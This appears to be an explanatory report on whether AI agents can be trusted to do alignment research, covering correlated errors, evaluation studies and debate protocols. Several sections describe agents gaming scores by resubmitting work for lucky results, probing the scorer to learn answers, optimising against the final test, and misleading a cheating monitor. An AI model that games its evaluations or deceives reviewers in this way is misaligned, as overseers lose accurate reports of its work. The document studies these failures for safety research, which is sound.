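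Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how a language model acquires its character, so an error in the theory could affect all ten. Shared training, methods and reviewers can also cause correlated errors. Some of these connections are easy to see, but others may be unknown until a shared assumption fails. For instance, if the next agent learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

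Comparing studies two at a time can miss connections between their errors. Suppose two fair coins decide which of three studies mislead. Study A misleads if the first coin lands heads, study B if the second does, and study C if the coins match. Any two of them mislead together a quarter of the time, just as independent studies would. But all three also mislead together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if they were independent.

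A company could reduce the problem by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but it would then have to trust whoever picked them. If an agent picked them, that choice would be another fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, which engineers use to combine evidence about the safety of other systems. These are in effect dependency graphs with probabilities attached, and they can include only the connections that somebody has thought of.

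### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

Human research has all these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse in agents' work, mainly because companies train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose reviewers would notice 90 of the 100 errors in a body of work, and training teaches the agents to avoid exactly those 90. The work now has 10 errors instead of 100, but reviewers will find none of them and can't tell it from work without errors. The argument therefore gives more reason to distrust a review that finds no errors than to think that agents make more mistakes than people.

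Some of the remaining errors may be ones that no human would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. This is easy to fix once someone points it out, but a reviewer wouldn't think to look for it. Agents may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. They also make the same errors as each other more often than human researchers do, and they produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

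Errors could do more damage when agents begin to design the measures that other agents try to improve. An unchecked error in a measure affects an unusually large number of results, because every result obtained by optimising that measure depends on it.

There is already some evidence that reviewers can be fooled. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI reviewers' ratings of agents' work can be surprisingly poorly correlated with actual progress. Agents that cheated and overstated their results got less done, but their work looked better. The reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it.

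### Why trial and error may come too late

Science has usually recovered from bad judgement because later work exposed it. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced physicists to give up the ether. Bowkis and colleagues accept that iteration works well where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well where they are hard to test, as in psychology.

The decisive test of an overall safety assessment is what the AI system does after deployment. If the assessment is wrong, the company learns this only after it has given a scheming agent real work and access, including a role in assessing its successor. By then the harm may be irreversible. A reader's comment on Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* contrasts this with research to make AI more capable, where people can always recover from a failure and try again.

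In mathematics, the false report about the quasithin groups went uncorrected for more than 20 years, and the delay mattered little. A company about to deploy a new agent can't wait that long for a correction.

This matters less if a scheming agent's first failures are small and visible, because the company would then have a chance to withdraw it and learn from the error. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. Their argument applies to later systems that could hide their intentions well enough to pass every test, and nobody knows how soon those will exist.

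### A score of 0.97

The best evidence about what agents can do in alignment research comes from problems with a numerical score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This setup stands in for the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies people would prefer.

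The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% would score 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

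Agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Every question had two possible answers, so an agent could learn the right one by changing its prediction and checking whether the score went up. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. Some trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. In a coding task where the models were supposed to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead.

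None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new datasets. The best one worked for both mathematics and code, while the other worked only for mathematics. They also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which could have been noise, and they suspect they applied it badly. Still, the 0.97 was measured on one dataset with two small models, and a manager who read only that agents had closed 97% of the gap would not know how narrow the test was.

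### What an expert missed in the logs

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by Arcadia Impact's alignment team, describes the team's attempts to judge such runs afterwards. In each run, four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred changes, each with a hypothesis and a result.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model invented bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing members. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work. But one agent had noticed that the scores were noisy and had submitted more than ten near-identical versions to get a lucky score. Another had stopped using the public measure and was optimising directly against the measure meant for the final evaluation.

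Repeated submissions raise the best score even when the work doesn't improve. If identical work gets scores that vary with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

The team found these cases by copying an agent's conversation partway through a run and asking the copy about its goal. The agent with the near-identical versions answered candidly, "I'm now sampling distinct configs in that band as independent draws." An agent could lie, so the method works only as long as agents answer honestly.

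In another run, the agents wrote a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude, and AI judges scored it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had found that the same text could score 5.75 or 3.0, so they kept resubmitting it. They went back to resubmitting after they were told to try something new, the scoring was changed and they were given a better draft. The researcher dismissed a repeat of this run entirely and so missed some real work in it, including data collection that one agent had begun.

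In the most successful run, the agents reached the top score immediately, which made the measure useless. They then designed harder tests for themselves and found a sound result, but it was difficult to check because their language had become almost unreadable. Late in the run, they wrote in one title that a result "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". The agents had recorded the detail, so this wasn't distillation loss, but the researchers could barely use it in that form.

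### The case for well-measured problems

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reply that much alignment research can go ahead now. Public benchmarks already measure many known failures, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Methods are judged by tests fixed in advance, rather than by the flawed human judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

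The August study covered ten such failures, mostly in small models. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tested each with about 30 minutes of training. A method scored well only if it improved every one of the three to five benchmarks for that failure. Agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them altogether. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the result. A monitor compared the paper with the code.

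The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to larger models. In ablation runs that optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods, compared with about $4 an hour for an agent. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after each score while the researchers had one attempt, and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy results.

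A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most often an agent had rerun an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final review for cheating, so the reviewer may have missed some cheating because it shared the researcher's blind spots.

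A reassuring summary can also hide a pattern in the results. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, concludes that the methods work "while preserving general capabilities". The paper uses the more careful wording "largely preserving". An appendix reports that the models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every method still passed, because the test was too small to distinguish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and the results independent, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The results are not fully independent, because they all use the same 200 prompts.

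### What the benchmarks leave open

Chen and colleagues make a good case for giving this kind of work to agents. A fix for sycophancy that still works on hidden tests is useful, and a mistake in it is unlikely to be catastrophic. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

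The study reports three limitations. Agents have nothing to optimise if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may appear only when a model works for days, so 30-minute experiments would miss them. The study also did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

Somebody also has to judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing, which is the fuzzy task that Bowkis and colleagues started with. Ten successful fixes are not an overall safety assessment, because a model can stop flattering its users and still be scheming, and a scheming model would have a reason to do well on the tests for all ten.

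The experiments also support the concern about correlated research. When Wen and colleagues let their agents choose their own directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy and 95% of those for power seeking used the same basic technique. Arcadia Impact repeated the blog-post run with a different Claude model, and its agents came up with the same unusual main evidence, the share of a testing program's code changes that Claude had written. Repeating such a run therefore provides much weaker confirmation than a second human team would.

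### Checking an argument by debate

One way to improve judgement on fuzzy tasks is to break them into questions that people can answer. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI defends a claim by dividing it into smaller claims, and another picks the one it thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that they pursue only one of the smaller claims at each step because an argument that people could check in full may be far too long even for an AI to write out.

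Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong. An opponent that knows where the flaw is can repeatedly halve the argument, each time choosing the half that contains the flaw. Ten halvings are enough to reach a single step, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the judge has to check only that step to reject the argument.

If the opponent doesn't know which step is faulty, it has to guess at every round and reaches the faulty step in about one debate in 1,000. In the other 999, the judge sees a correct step, just as it would if the whole argument were sound. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw by random checks, the judge would have to examine 950 different steps, which is almost the whole argument.

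Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. Both sides can know that a conclusion is false without either being able to find the faulty step. One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factor the number.

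Debaters could construct such arguments for every physics question in the study. The dishonest debater kept choosing plausible supporting claims, each with about an even chance of being true even if the debater's answer was wrong. After enough of these, some claim was probably false, but even the debater didn't know which. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because it isn't too long or because it fails only if many steps are wrong.

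### Prover and estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's role. One AI, the prover, still divides the claim into smaller ones, but the other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and predicts whether it is too high or too low. Its reward is larger the further off the estimator was.

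With the flawed 1,000-step argument, the estimator can give each step a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. The prover can't locate the flaw either, so it will almost certainly pick a correct step and show that the estimator was off by 0.1 percentage points. This earns the prover almost no reward, so a dishonest prover no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaw even it can't find.

But an estimator could answer a correct 1,000-step argument the same way, and an honest prover would also earn almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. Roughly, if each smaller claim has a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number. For a chain of 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000.

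An argument from many studies can do much better. Suppose 600 of 900 studies find that a drug works. At least 150 of the 600 would have to be wrong before the rest fell short of a majority. An estimator that denies the conclusion must therefore give these 600 studies, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong, and an honest prover can point to a sound one and collect a large reward. In this case ρ is 4.

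The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller question correctly. An honest estimator needs only somewhat more computing power to match any dishonest prover on average, even if the argument is unstable. So when the conditions fail, the protocol tends to reject good arguments rather than accept bad ones. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those parts of an argument in Lean and keeping debate for less exact evidence.

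The theorem behind the protocol was wrong at first because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it needed the overall probability of each claim. Three of the six authors found and fixed the mistake, and the acknowledgements thank Lean for not accepting another author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. By then, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) had already based its outline of a safety argument on the protocol, which was unpublished at the time. The error was repairable, and the safety case sketch had stated the stability assumption openly.

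### Evidence that fails together

Prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the problem of combining correlated studies. If each of the 600 favourable studies has a 5% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that 150 are wrong is practically zero. But with a ρ of 4, stability guarantees only that the chance is at most 20%. It could be that high if a shared flaw had a 20% chance of invalidating a quarter of the studies. The corrected theorem allows for correlated errors because it doesn't rely on independence, so adding more studies of the same kind doesn't improve the guarantee.

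The first version of the protocol achieved stability by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, but its authors admitted that the protocol could not verify that the evidence was independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a student's forum note that experts had not checked, calculates that even a correlation of 0.01 makes any number of studies worth at most 100 independent ones. This result agrees with the formula Kohli used for AI judges.

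An estimator can account for known correlations because it assigns a probability to every combination of answers. Ten claims have 1,024 combinations, but 50 have more than 10¹⁵. The guarantee is therefore practical only if each claim divides into a handful of smaller ones.

The protocol also needs a rule for deriving the main claim from the smaller ones. In the drug example, the rule is to count the studies, but an overall safety assessment would need a rule that reflects how the studies' errors are connected, which nobody knows. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, conclude that existing debate protocols are not suitable for evaluating such assessments.

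People must also judge the simplest questions correctly. Buhl and colleagues list good human input among the assumptions of their safety argument. If judges consistently overrate some kind of experiment, debaters will learn to rely on it.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how serious these problems are. Researchers could give agents the records of finished projects whose outcomes they can't have seen in training, and test whether the agents reach the right conclusions. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, helped by agents, tries to find them.
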